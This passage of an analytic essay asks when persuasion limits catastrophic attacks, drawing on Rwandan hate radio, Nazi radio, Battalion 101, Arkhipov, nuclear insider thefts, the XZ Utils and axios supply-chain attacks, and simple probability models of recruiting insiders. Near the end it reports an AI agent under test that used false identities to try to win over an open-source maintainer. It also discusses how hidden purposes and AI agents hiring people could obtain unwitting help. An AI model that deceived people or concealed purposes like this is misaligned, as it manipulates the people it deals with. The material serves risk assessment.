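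He used radio engineers' software to predict RTLM's signal in every 90-metre square of the country, and from that worked out what share of each village could receive the station. He then compared villages within the same commune, a district of about ten villages, and adjusted for their altitude and their distance from the transmitter. He measured participation by the number of people whom local courts prosecuted in each of 1,065 villages. In simplified form, he estimated

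log(people prosecuted) = β × (share of village with reception) + (village characteristics) + (commune effect)

The estimate of β was about 0.5, so a village with full reception had about 65 percent more people prosecuted than a similar village with none (e^0.5 ≈ 1.65). Most villages had poor reception, so the effect across the country was much smaller.

Two checks support the result. Reception of Radio Rwanda, the far less extreme state station, had no detectable effect on prosecutions, so access to radio as such does not explain the difference. In a household survey from 1999 and 2000, mothers in villages with better RTLM reception reported more deaths among their children, mainly their sons, which is consistent with killers targeting males more often during the genocide.

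The broadcasts also affected villages that could not receive them. Militia violence in a village was higher when a larger share of the people living within 10 kilometres had reception. An increase of 18 percentage points in that share, a typical difference between villages, was associated with 48 percent more militia participation. Reception farther away made no difference, and Yanagizawa-Drott found no such spillover among civilians who acted outside the militias.

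He attributes about 51,000 participants, or 10 percent of the total, to RTLM. The share is 29 percent for militia violence and 6.5 percent for violence by other civilians. Of the roughly 22,000 militia participants he attributes to RTLM, about 16,000 came from spillovers and 6,000 from reception in their own villages. The spillover figure is imprecise, because the lower end of its statistical range is about a quarter of the central estimate.

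### Recruitment face to face

In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, a condensed version of a 2007 article, Straus disputes the popular view that radio sent ordinary people out to kill. In 2002 he surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators who had confessed, chosen at random in 15 prisons. About 85 percent of those who answered said radio had not led them to take part. None named radio as the most important reason. Most described local officials and violent young men recruiting other men in person at homes, markets and bars. The perpetrators may have lied, but their answers are more believable because blaming the radio would have been a convenient excuse.

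Straus also notes that most of the killing took place in the month after the president's death, but the most inflammatory surviving broadcasts date from mid-May onwards. This evidence is thin, because only four of the 34 transcripts he analysed are known to come from that first month. He also estimated where people could hear RTLM under four different assumptions, and none of the estimates matched the places where violence began earliest. The tribunal that tried the station's leaders listed about ten cases in which RTLM named a person or place and an attack followed. Straus argues that such attacks would make up a small part of the genocide even if the true number were 20 times as high.

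Straus accepts that radio had some effect. The minority who said radio had incited them had committed more violence than the others and had more often led attacks, although violent men may have preferred RTLM. In his account, the station encouraged some leaders, helped them coordinate and showed everyone else who held power. Straus still described radio's effects as "conditional and marginal" in the reprint of his original article, *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019), five years after Yanagizawa-Drott had published his estimate.

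### Reception and listening

In *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, Danning (2018) makes a different criticism. He was working for an American free-speech organisation when he wrote it. Yanagizawa-Drott measured where people could receive RTLM but had no data on who listened. Studies of Zambia and Kenya show people carrying radios to the fields and listening together in bars and markets, and Danning thinks Rwandans did much the same. He also repeats an account of a militia member who spent his mornings listening to the radio on the roof of his shop, then told people what he had heard. People in two villages with different reception may therefore have heard nearly the same broadcasts.

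This objection weakens confidence in the number but does not show that the number is too high. If people in villages with poor reception often heard RTLM anyway, the broadcasts affected both groups of villages, and comparing them would miss part of the effect.

Danning also tested whether reception helps to predict violence. He fitted Yanagizawa-Drott's model to three quarters of the villages and used it to predict, for pairs of the remaining villages, which had more participants. The model was right 64.4 percent of the time with the reception data and 64.5 percent without. Danning takes this as a sign that the reception measure is flawed. But a typical difference in reception changed participation by only 12 or 13 percent, and villages differ in many other ways that affect violence, so reception could have a real effect and still rarely change which of two villages had more participants.

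He also cites the sociologist Hollie Nyseth Brehm, who analysed the same data by commune instead of by village and found no significant link between RTLM coverage and killing. Her result is weaker evidence against Yanagizawa-Drott's finding than it seems, because his method relies on differences between neighbouring villages in the same commune, and averaging over the commune removes them. The remaining differences are mostly between regions, and the station's choice of transmitter sites could distort that comparison.

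### Where the Rwandan studies conflict

Much of this evidence is compatible, as Danning acknowledges. If RTLM accounted for one participant in ten, the other nine would have taken part without it, which fits what most of the prisoners told Straus. The spillovers fit too, because a man whom a militia recruited at his door could truthfully say that the radio had not led him to take part, even if the militia's leader had acted on a broadcast. Yanagizawa-Drott uses Straus's interviews to explain his results in this way.

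Straus and Yanagizawa-Drott do disagree about the militias. Armed groups probably did most of the killing, so if RTLM caused 29 percent of militia participation, its effect was not marginal. They also disagree about how far the station reached. Straus concluded that RTLM's signal probably did not reach many of the places where people were killed, partly because a technician had testified that the transmitter on Mount Muhe, in the west, was weaker than the 100-watt one in the capital, Kigali. Yanagizawa-Drott used specifications from Rwanda's broadcasting agency, which listed the Mount Muhe transmitter at 1,000 watts. If the agency is right, the station probably reached more of the country than the technician's testimony implied.

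Timing remains an open question. Yanagizawa-Drott counted participants over the whole genocide, so his method cannot show which broadcasts mattered or when. An earlier study by Nyseth Brehm, which Danning also cites, found that violence began sooner in communes with better RTLM coverage, contrary to Straus's reading.

Yanagizawa-Drott's comparison is stronger evidence that RTLM increased participation than participants' own accounts are, because people often do not know what caused them to act. His 10 percent figure is much less certain than the direction of the effect.

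### Nazi radio and listeners who already agreed

*Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) also compared places with better and worse access to radio, and it gives a similar picture of who responds to propaganda. While the democratic government controlled political news, support for the Nazis grew more slowly where access was better. After Hitler became chancellor in 1933, the Nazis took over the radio and the effect reversed. According to an earlier version of the paper under the same title, by Zhuravskaya, Enikolopov and colleagues, one month of Nazi broadcasts was enough to undo the damage that radio had done to the party's vote since 1930.

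Once the Nazis were in power, radio helped them enrol party members and led more citizens to commit antisemitic acts and denounce Jews to the authorities. Adena and colleagues found that antisemitic broadcasts worked best in places with a long history of antisemitism and backfired in places where it had historically been low.

An average effect can therefore be small because propaganda moves some people strongly and repels others. A government that can choose where to recruit cares about the places where the message works. The German findings also suggest that before 1933 the Nazis lacked access to radio rather than the ability to persuade. They already had propagandists, but their opponents controlled the radio until the Nazis took office. Nazi broadcasts then became effective almost at once.

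### Ordinary men who could refuse

Some perpetrators killed without being persuaded of much. The German police drafted middle-aged, mostly working-class men from Hamburg into Reserve Police Battalion 101. Such battalions usually had about 500 men (Browning 1991). In July 1942 their commander, Major Trapp, received orders to have them massacre the Jews of Józefów, a Polish village. In an excerpt from *Ordinary Men*, his history of the battalion, Browning (2024) recounts that Trapp wept as he explained the task and offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. At least 80 percent of the battalion's men eventually became killers.

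Fear of punishment does not explain this. In 45 years of postwar trials, no defendant or defence lawyer documented a case in which refusing to kill unarmed civilians had led to the severe punishment defendants said they feared. In this battalion, Trapp protected the men who refused.

Indoctrination explains it poorly too. The police received a month of ideological training during basic training and weekly sessions afterwards. Browning read the surviving material and found only two articles entirely about Jews in about 200 issues of the police's training circulars. He thinks the prose of one "may have put readers to sleep". The only article for reservists was meant to cheer up men who found their duties dull. It appeared in September 1942, after Battalion 101 had carried out two mass shootings.

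Browning gives more weight to conformity. Many of the men admitted worrying about how their comrades would see them. He finds this telling because obedience, which shifts the blame to someone else, would have been a better excuse. In a talk reported by Illinois State University, he said that those who opted out had to accept being seen as weak.

He compares the battalion with psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which a scientist told volunteers to give another person what they believed were painful electric shocks. In the standard version, two thirds of volunteers continued to the strongest shocks. When volunteers sat with actors who posed as fellow participants and refused to continue, 90 percent also refused.

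Propaganda is still relevant to the Holocaust. Browning thinks that war and racist stereotypes together led the policemen to feel no obligation to Jews, and years of propaganda had spread those stereotypes. But nearly all the men had lived with the same propaganda, so it cannot explain why some shot and others stepped aside.

### Changing what people want or what they expect

Propaganda can make people want to join an attack or expect that others will join. These effects are easy to confuse because both lead more people to take part, but they depend on different conditions.

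In an invented village of 100 men, ten will attack their neighbours whatever anyone else does, and 30 will never do so. The other 60 will join only if they expect at least 30 men to take part, because a large group is safer and the authorities are unlikely to punish so many. At first everyone expects only the ten to attack, so only ten do. A preacher of hatred who turns five of the 60 into unconditional attackers raises the number to 15. If a broadcast instead convinces the 60 that most of the village is about to join, they all take part, which brings the number to 70. The broadcast's prediction has come true, although it has not changed what any of the men wanted.

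The preacher could reach the same total by converting people, but would have to win over 20 men before the rest followed. If the 60 already expected a large attack, the broadcast would add no participants.

RTLM seems to have worked in both ways. It spread hatred, and it told listeners that the new government wanted Tutsi dead and would not punish people for killing them or taking their property. Many perpetrators later spoke about looting. Listeners also learned that refusing could be dangerous, and militias and the army did kill thousands of Hutu who opposed the genocide. Under El-Sayed and colleagues' taxonomy, this part of the message was coercion, so the 10 percent reflects coercion as well as persuasion.

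In an earlier version of his paper, Yanagizawa-Drott (2012) built a model in which mass media increase violence by helping people coordinate, apart from any effect of the content. He later found that militia participation barely rose with reception at low levels but climbed steeply once a large part of the village could hear the station. This fits the model, as one would expect such a pattern if men needed to know that their neighbours had heard the same thing. However, few villages had such good reception, and Yanagizawa-Drott acknowledges that his data cannot separate coordination from beliefs that spread by word of mouth.

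To shift people's expectations about what others will do, a speaker needs a public channel and a reputation for speaking for those in power, and RTLM had both. Eloquence matters less. So does tailoring an argument to one listener, because people learn little from a private message about what their neighbours will do.

Military coups show how far expectations alone can decide an outcome. *Seizing Power*, Singh's study of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, treats a coup as a coordination game in which each officer wants to do what the others are doing and, to avoid the losing side, joins the side he expects to win. Plotters therefore try to seize the main radio station and announce that the army is already with them. If enough officers believe the broadcast, it becomes true, though none of them has changed his politics. *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, a review in The Strategy Bridge, points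 to a weakness in one of Singh's own examples, Ghana in 1967, where plotters controlled the messages but failed when loyal mid-level officers arrested them. *When Coups Win*, a 2026 paper by Capozza, also models coups as a coordination problem, but includes only people with weapons, command or access to the centre of power. In that model, winning over a crowd adds nothing to a coup's chances.

### What a 10 percent effect means

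At least 500,000 people died in the Rwandan genocide. If deaths rose in proportion to the number of participants, the radio station RTLM caused about 50,000 of them. Yanagizawa-Drott calls that assumption speculative, and the true figure could be higher or lower.

The share of deaths attributed to RTLM would be higher if militias killed more people per member than other civilians did. If militias did three quarters of the killing, for example, Yanagizawa-Drott's estimates of 29 percent for militias and 6.5 percent for other civilians would attribute about 23 percent of the deaths to RTLM, or roughly 117,000. The share would be lower if the extra participants made little difference to the number of people killed. Attackers usually came in groups, averaging 116 people by Straus's count, and a group that was 10 percent smaller might have killed just as many. The organisers might also have replaced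 RTLM with other methods, such as more house-to-house recruiting or harsher broadcasts on the state station. Yanagizawa-Drott's calculation does not account for this possibility.

Even if RTLM caused only 1 percent of the deaths, that would be 5,000 people, more than died in the attacks of 11 September 2001 and enough by itself to count as catastrophic harm. Yet the station's propaganda was probably not the binding constraint on the genocide, because about 90 percent of the participants would have taken part without it. Straus attributes the speed of the killing to a civil war, a long history of classifying people by ethnicity, and a state that could mobilise people in every locality. The organisers depended on mass cooperation, but they obtained most of it through officials, neighbours and armed men.

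The 10 percent figure also comes from a station with a weak signal. According to Danning, RTLM reached an average of only 19 percent of a village's area, and it reached half or more in 104 of the 1,065 villages. If the effect in those 104 villages held everywhere, a station with full national coverage would have raised participation by far more than 10 percent.

During the genocide, Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the United Nations force in Rwanda, asked other countries to jam RTLM. The US Department of Defense put the cost at about $4 million, and American officials decided against it. Their objections included Rwanda's sovereignty and freedom of speech. The cost works out to $80 per death if RTLM caused 50,000 deaths, and $800 if it caused 5,000. Most of the killing was over within a month, so jamming would have had to begin almost immediately to prevent most of those deaths.

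## When does one person's consent stand between an attacker and disaster?

The organisers of the Rwandan genocide needed hundreds of thousands of participants, but almost none of them was individually essential. In other pathways, the means of causing a catastrophe already exist, but using them requires the consent of a person who holds a key, a vote or a password. Navies, nuclear plants and software projects deliberately make that consent hard to get. An attacker who could talk such a person into consenting might need few materials and little money.

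### Arkhipov and Petrov

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships were hunting the Soviet submarine B-59. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. In the popular account, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, wanted to fire it, but three officers had to agree, and only Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, refused.

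The witnesses tell it differently. Vadim Orlov, who led B-59's radio intercept team, recalled in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002) that Savitsky flew into a rage under the American signalling charges and threatened to sink the ships. In his account, Savitsky then consulted Arkhipov and the deputy political officer, calmed down and decided to surface.

The National Security Archive (2022), a research institute in Washington, reports another version from Ryurik Ketov, who commanded a different submarine in the brigade. According to Ketov, B-59 had already surfaced when the Americans' aggressive manoeuvres convinced Savitsky that war had begun. He called for a dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer was blocking the narrow stairway down from the tower. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and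 calmed him. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. The historian Serhii Plokhy gives much the same account.

Neither Orlov nor Ketov saw what happened on the tower. Arkhipov did, and he described it in a 1997 talk, translated as *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, but left out his own part. He said that searchlights had blinded the men on the bridge, and that once the captain could see again, it became clear that an American plane was firing past the submarine. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) reports that the other submarine commanders do not believe Savitsky would have ordered the crew to ready the torpedo.

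It is also unclear whether Savitsky could have fired B-59's nuclear torpedo. Svetlana Savranskaya of the National Security Archive has said that two other officers would have had to confirm the order. On another submarine, the officer responsible for the nuclear torpedo told his captain that they could not arm it without permission from headquarters. If he meant a physical lock and B-59 had one too, its officers could not have launched the torpedo even if they had all agreed. Orlov thought an accident was the greater danger.

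Arkhipov probably did calm his captain, Savitsky, but the evidence that he prevented a launch is much weaker. Nobody was trying to manipulate the officers of B-59, though Ketov's version suggests that a manipulator would only have had to convince Savitsky that a nuclear war had started, even if he didn't favour one. Arkhipov seems to have stopped him by persuasion.

Stanislav Petrov's case is an even weaker example of one person preventing a war. According to the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*, he was on duty at the command centre for the Soviet early-warning satellites on 26 September 1983 when the system reported five missiles coming from the United States. He correctly judged that the alarm was false; sunlight on high clouds had triggered it.

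Petrov could not launch missiles, however. The computer sent such alarms up the chain of command automatically, and at least three higher levels would have assessed this one. Soviet forces were organised to retaliate after absorbing an attack, so the leadership would probably have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before firing. Petrov's judgement took courage and made a terrible mistake less likely, but an attacker who fooled him would still have had to fool several more officers and probably fake a nuclear explosion.

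### Insiders at nuclear sites

It is clearer that nuclear thieves need insiders (people with authorised access) than that anyone needed Petrov. Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, report that insiders committed or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, a trusted, long-serving employee, stole 1.5 kilograms of weapons-usable uranium from a Russian plant. In 1998 a group of insiders at one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons facilities tried to steal 18.5 kilograms, potentially enough for a bomb.

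Terrorists have rarely sought this kind of help. Crenshaw (2017), in *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism*, summarises a study by Hegghammer and Dæhli of threats to nuclear facilities between 1960 and 2013. They confirmed only one serious insider attack, the African National Congress's 1982 bombing of a South African nuclear power plant that had not yet begun operating. The insider had approached the organisation. Hegghammer and Dæhli think insiders are generally more likely to volunteer than to be recruited, because recruiting them is difficult and costly and terrorists have easier options. Some people became radicalised while working at nuclear facilities but left those jobs before joining a jihadist group, apparently without realising that their access might be useful.

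An insider also sabotaged the Doel 4 reactor in Belgium in August 2014, according to the US National Academies. The damage was costly but released no radioactive material. Investigators never identified the saboteur, so nobody knows whether an outsider was involved.

These findings don't settle how much persuasion matters. If terrorists seldom approach insiders because insiders almost always refuse, a much better persuader could open a pathway that is now closed. If terrorists are mainly afraid that an insider will report them, such a persuader might make much less difference. Hegghammer and Dæhli want the authorities to encourage that fear by making terrorist groups suspect that any insider who volunteers is an intelligence agent.

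The fear of being reported may be exaggerated, because colleagues often fail to report warning signs. Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear power plants before the Yemeni authorities arrested him in 2010 for alleged involvement in al-Qaeda. Bunn and Sagan recount that he warned fellow union members to "look out" if a holy war came, and apparently none of them reported it. In a study they cite, 97 percent of insiders who sabotaged computer systems had already worried a supervisor or colleague. But a colleague's remark is easier to ignore than a stranger's request to steal uranium, so people may report direct approaches more often.

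### XZ Utils

The clearest case of an attacker winning over one particular person is the attack on XZ Utils, a free file-compression program included in many versions of Linux. Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), someone using the name Jia Tan sent him a harmless improvement in October 2021, and many more followed. From April 2022, other accounts, probably fakes, complained that Collin was slow and pressed him to hand over control. By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could change the code directly.

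In February 2024 Jia Tan added a hidden backdoor that would have let the attacker run commands on a large number of servers without logging in. The developer Andres Freund discovered it about five weeks later, when most of the affected Linux systems had included it only in test versions.

The attacker evidently had the skill to write the backdoor but not the access to put it in place, so for a time Collin's trust was the binding constraint. It is less clear how much the pressure campaign contributed. The *Timeline* concludes that it worked, but Collin wrote in May 2022 that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role, before the harshest messages arrived in June. Collin was overstretched, had long-term mental health problems and needed help, which Jia Tan was providing. Jia Tan persuaded him mostly through more than two years of competent work, and a more eloquent attacker might not have done it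 much faster.

Collin's trust was also not enough for the attack to succeed. The backdoor caused errors that other developers' testing tools picked up, and Jia Tan rushed to hide the cause. Meanwhile another developer, who didn't know about the attack, proposed a change to a different program that would apparently have defeated it.

A faster deception in 2026 gave the attacker even less time. Posing as a company's founder, the attacker spent about two weeks deceiving the lead maintainer of axios, another widely used piece of software, and gained control of his computer. According to the maintainer's account, quoted in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026), outsiders spotted the first malicious version within about 40 minutes. The malicious versions were gone from the public registry in under three hours.

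AI systems can attempt this kind of deception too. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes an AI agent under test that used false identities to try to win over an open-source maintainer. The maintainer refused its malicious code, and the institute found no resulting real-world harm.

### Any one of ten, or all three

How much an attacker gains from being more persuasive depends on how many people could grant access and how many of them must do so. The numbers in the following calculations are invented. A person "yields" if they give the attacker what the attacker needs, whether knowingly or by mistake, and each person yields with probability 0.02.

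Suppose that any one of ten people could grant access and that the attacker approaches each of them once. The chance that at least one yields is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18

Suppose an attacker needs any one of ten people to yield, and each does so with a probability of 0.02. If the attacker becomes twice as persuasive, that probability rises to 0.04 and the chance that at least one person yields rises from 18 to about 34 percent (1 − 0.96¹⁰). With 100 people, the chance rises from 87 to 98 percent. The proportional increase is smaller in a larger group because someone is more likely to yield even to the less persuasive attacker.

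Now suppose that three particular people must all consent, as officers with separate keys might have to. The chance is

0.02³ = 0.000008

or 8 in a million. Doubling the attacker's persuasiveness multiplies this by eight, to 64 in a million. The chance is still tiny, but each further improvement counts three times over. An attacker ten times as persuasive as the original one, with a 20 percent chance of winning over each person, would succeed 0.8 percent of the time, which is a thousandfold increase.

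This protection relies on the three people deciding independently. If one lie, such as a false report that war has begun, would convince either all of them or none, the chance goes back up to 2 percent, 2,500 times as high. The officers of B-59 faced the same heat, exhaustion and poor communications, so a second or third signature might have added little protection. In Ketov's version, Arkhipov was useful because he had seen something Savitsky had missed.

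Threats can also defeat a rule that requires several people to agree. In Northern Ireland in 2004, thieves took the families of two bank managers hostage and got into a vault that only the two men together could open. Bunn and Sagan cite one database in which groups of insiders committed about 10 percent of the crimes. Yet none of the nuclear security experts in a survey rated a conspiracy of insiders as a highly credible threat.

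### When people report the approach

So far the attacker has been able to ask everyone without any risk. Suppose instead that each approach has a 2 percent chance of success and a 10 percent chance that the person reports it, which ends the plot. In the other 88 percent of cases, the person refuses and keeps quiet. If the attacker can keep finding new people to approach, the chance of succeeding before the first report is

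0.02 / (0.02 + 0.10) ≈ 0.17

Doubling persuasiveness raises the attacker's chance of success to 0.04 / 0.14, or about 29 percent. Halving the reporting rate to 5 percent has the same effect, because only the ratio between the two rates matters. If nobody ever reported an approach, even a very unpersuasive attacker would eventually succeed.

With only ten people to approach, the attacker may run out of targets before anyone gives in or reports the attempt. The chance of success with ten targets is 12 percent. Doubling persuasiveness would raise it to 22 percent, but halving the reporting rate would raise it only to 15 percent.

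| Who must yield | Chance of success | With doubled persuasiveness | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of 10, no reports | 18% | 34% | 1.8-fold |
| Any one of 100, no reports | 87% | 98% | 1.1-fold |
| All of 3, no reports | 0.0008% | 0.0064% | 8-fold |
| Any one of 10, 10% report | 12% | 22% | 1.8-fold |
| Any one of an unlimited number, 10% report | 17% | 29% | 1.7-fold |

Reports also matter when three people must all consent. The figure of 8 in a million assumes that the attacker gets only one try with each of them. If people reported an attempt either at once or never, and the attacker could keep returning to each person until they consented or reported, the chance would be (0.02 / 0.12)³, or about 0.5 percent, which is almost 600 times as high. Someone who has refused once is probably harder to win over the second time, so this figure is an upper limit. Still, an organisation that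 relies on several people's consent also needs them to report the attempts they turn down.

A skilled manipulator may persuade more people and alarm fewer. If persuasiveness doubled and the reporting rate halved, the chance of success with unlimited targets would be 0.04 / 0.09, or 44 percent. Jia Tan nearly eliminated the risk of being reported, because for two years there was nothing improper to report, and maintainers can't report every helpful volunteer without driving volunteers away.

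The attacker can also do better by choosing whom to approach. Suppose nine of the ten people would never yield and the tenth would yield with probability 0.20, which leaves the average at 0.02. An attacker who knew this would approach only the tenth person and succeed 20 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent when all ten are alike. Resentment at work may be one clue to who would yield. In the study of computer sabotage that Bunn and Sagan cite, 92 percent of cases followed a setback at work, such as a dismissal or a dispute with an employer.

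### Where persuasion binds and where detection does

Persuasion is most likely to be the binding constraint when a few specific people must all agree, cannot be replaced, and have independent sources of information. A nuclear weapon that needs several officers' consent is an example if the crew can fire it without a code from elsewhere, since otherwise persuading them would not be enough.

Detection is more likely to be the binding constraint when an attacker can choose among many people and needs only one of them to agree. Thousands of volunteers maintain widely used software, and if one turns the attacker down, the attacker can try another. Better persuasion then reduces the number of people the attacker has to approach, but the attack is stopped when someone reports an approach or notices what the attacker does with the access. In both the XZ Utils and axios attacks, the maintainer had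 already yielded, and other people's checks limited the damage.

Detection helps only if someone acts on it. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at the Y-12 site in Tennessee, which stores enough uranium for thousands of nuclear weapons. They set off several alarms, but a new system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards no longer checked every one. An organisation that urges its staff to report every odd message could likewise receive so many false reports that it stops checking them all.

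Even an attacker who gets access and avoids detection may not cause a catastrophe. Smirnov's 1.5 kilograms of uranium were far too little for a bomb. If access led to catastrophe once in 100 times, an 18 percent chance of finding a willing person among ten would mean a 0.18 percent chance of catastrophe. A perfect persuader could raise that to at most 1 percent. To raise it further, the attacker would need better materials, skill or luck.

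## If willing people are scarce, is persuasion what supplies them?

An attacker who lacks helpers can try to talk people into helping, but can also pay them, threaten them, give them orders, look for people who already agree, hide the purpose of the work, or use machines. Better persuasion makes a catastrophe more likely only if it brings in help that these other methods would not.

### Payment

Paying people gives them more to gain by helping, without changing their opinions. Russia's sabotage campaign in Europe is a well-documented recent example. *Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen* (Sahuquillo, 2026) reports that Russia lost many of its agents to expulsions after it invaded Ukraine and now outsources operations to amateurs, including students recruited on Telegram. According to the news site The Insider, researchers at the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism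 (ICCT) and the think tank GLOBSEC had recorded 110 incidents by September 2025. Their update, ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), added 41.

The work is badly paid. The news site Charter 97 (2026) reports payments from a few dollars for graffiti to $10,000 for more serious crimes. Kinga Redlowska, who studies how Russia finances sabotage, says in The Sun's *£10 for graffiti & £7,000 for MURDER* (2026) that recruiters have "almost a pricing menu". If people willing to commit arson were scarce, recruiters would presumably have to pay them more. According to a headline summary of Euractiv's *How money drives Russia’s sabotage campaign in Europe* (2026), money rather than ideology recruits these "disposable agents".

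None of these attacks came near the scale of a catastrophe, though, and the price of hiring an arsonist is weak evidence of what it would take to hire someone to knowingly help with mass murder. Most people would presumably refuse to help at any price. Aum Shinrikyo had millions of dollars to spend and still lacked the right specialist.

Money also attracts unreliable people. Jeremy Weinstein's *Resources and the Information Problem in Rebel Recruitment* argues that rebel groups with wealth to hand out fill up with opportunists who care little about the group's long-term aims. Russia has had similar trouble using members of the mercenary group Wagner as go-betweens, which saves money but makes its operations less competent and less secret, according to Novinite's *Wagner Operatives Recruited to Carry Out Sabotage Across Europe*. European security services say they have prevented more attacks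 than have succeeded.

Payments leave traces too. ICCT and GLOBSEC had identified 172 perpetrators by February 2026, up from 131 five months earlier. But investigators may catch only the recruit, and may do so too late. In The Times' *Russia’s ‘disposable’ saboteurs spread chaos across Europe* (2026), Redlowska notes that cryptocurrency and informal cash services move money faster than police and courts can cooperate across borders. She adds that even failed attacks serve Russia by spreading fear. A group planning one large attack could not tolerate so many failures and arrests.

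### Threats and orders

Threats can take the place of money, but only for someone who can carry them out and stop people from leaving. Beber and Blattman (2013), in *The Logic of Child Soldiering and Coercion*, model a rebel leader who sees whether a task succeeds but not how hard the recruit tried. In the version for adults, a recruit who puts in effort a succeeds with probability a, and the effort costs the recruit a². The leader decides what the recruit gets after a success (u_G) and after a failure (u_B), and either can be a punishment, which counts as a negative number. The recruit's expected payoff is

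a × u_G + (1 − a) × u_B − a²

and the recruit does best by choosing a = (u_G − u_B)/2. Effort therefore depends only on the gap between the two outcomes. A reward of 0.5 for success, with nothing for failure, produces an effort of 0.25. So does a punishment of 0.5 for failure, with nothing for success. But the rewarded recruit has an expected payoff of about 0.06 and the threatened one −0.44, so the threatened recruit will run away if leaving offers anything better than −0.44. Leaders can rely on coercion when recruits have nowhere better to go, and they prefer it when punishment is cheap, for instance because they have few civilian supporters to lose.

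The Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda forced thousands of young people to join and used violence to keep them. Beber and Blattman conclude from interviews and a survey of former recruits that the group kept children because they were easier to indoctrinate and misinform than adults and had more trouble escaping. Indoctrination seems to have mattered most. A recruit who wrongly believes that escape is hopeless will stay without being guarded, so manipulation was useful even to a well-armed group.

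A leader within a hierarchy may need neither threats nor much persuasion. The Soviet anthrax scientists went to Kazakhstan because the state sent them, and most of Reserve Police Battalion 101 killed on orders they could have refused. But orders fail when subordinates doubt that their superiors have the right to give them or will stay in power. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners who had declared a state of emergency wanted elite KGB troops to storm the Russian parliament. The troops' commanders balked, and the coup collapsed within three days of starting.

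Command and coercion both require the attacker to hold power already. A commander has subordinates and a warlord has armed men, but a small group of plotters usually has neither. The group might take a hostage or impersonate someone's boss, though impersonation is a form of manipulation.

### Finding people who already agree

A recruiter can also search for people who are already willing instead of persuading others. In OCCRP's *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’*, Indrek Kannik, who directs an Estonian security institute, calls Russia's mass recruitment on social media "trash fishing". Very few people respond, but the posts cost almost nothing.

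If one reader in 10,000 accepts an offer, a post with 100,000 readers brings in ten people. Doubling either the message's persuasiveness or its readership would bring in 20. When messages take so little effort to send, the recruiter will usually find it easier to enlarge the audience than to make the message more persuasive.

Identifying committed volunteers is harder than finding volunteers. *Who Can We Trust with a Gun?* examines how armed groups try to select recruits who will do their duty with little supervision, when opportunists have reason to hide their motives. Suppose one volunteer in 1,000 is committed, and a screening test passes 90 percent of committed volunteers and 5 percent of the rest. About 51 of every 1,000 volunteers would pass, and less than 2 percent of those who passed would be committed. If the group added a second, independent test of the same accuracy, about 24 percent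 of those who passed both would be committed. An AI system that improved screening could therefore help a group a great deal without persuading anyone.

Searching for willing people doesn't help when only a few people could do the job. Plotters who need the officers of one submarine, or the maintainer of one program, have to deal with whoever holds those positions.

### Helpers who do not know the purpose

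In February 2017, two women killed Kim Jong-nam, half-brother of North Korea's leader, by smearing the nerve agent VX on his face at Kuala Lumpur airport. Both said they had thought it was a prank for a television show. If they were telling the truth, the plotters carried out a chemical weapon attack without needing the women who applied the poison to be willing to kill.

Hiding the purpose of a task misrepresents information, so it counts as manipulation under El-Sayed and colleagues' taxonomy. But it changes only what helpers believe about the task, not their values. After the job is done, a convert to the cause may keep quiet and help again, whereas a deceived helper has no reason to protect the plotters and may go to the police on learning the truth.

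The borderline cases involve omission. Most employers leave out reasons that their workers would not care about, which deceives nobody. An omission becomes manipulation when the employer relies on a misunderstanding that keeps the worker from refusing.

Hiding a purpose also takes a different skill from persuading someone. The organiser has to divide the work into tasks that each look harmless, and then a plain job advertisement may be enough to recruit people. An AI system could therefore be good at getting unwitting help even if it is mediocre at changing opinions.

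Some tasks cannot be made to look harmless. Charter 97 reports that Russia has used refugees who may not realise they are working for the Kremlin, but a person who sets fire to a warehouse knows that it is arson, even without knowing who is paying. Dividing the work also has a technical drawback. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's history of weapons programmes suggests that people learn slowly when they are not allowed to talk to one another, so the method suits errands better than difficult laboratory work.

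### AI agents that hire people

AI agents have begun to pay people for help. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026 so that AI agents could hire people for physical tasks, now advertises more than 787,000 profiles. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined the 303 listings publicly visible on 20 February. The median offer was $25 per worker, and the median listing drew 29 applications. About a third of the listings came through channels meant for software, although a person may have been behind any of them.

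Some listings sought help with abuses such as impersonation and fraudulent accounts. Mehta and Deshkumar found that seven simple screening rules would have flagged 52 listings with only one false alarm, but the site had no such screening. They also note that workers see the task but not its purpose. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an AI agent could commit physical crimes by hiring people to do what it can't, such as drive a car or move objects.

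The market is still small. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) found 779 listings for actual tasks on RentAHuman on 31 May, of which 72 were labelled as posted by an agent or bot. More than half of the 779 had already been cancelled, and two rival sites were almost empty. The labels are unreliable, because in February the site had marked 300 of 303 posters as human, including every one that used a software channel. A reporter who looked for work on the site earned nothing (Ars Technica, *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman*, 2026). For ordinary errands, willing people far outnumber the jobs.

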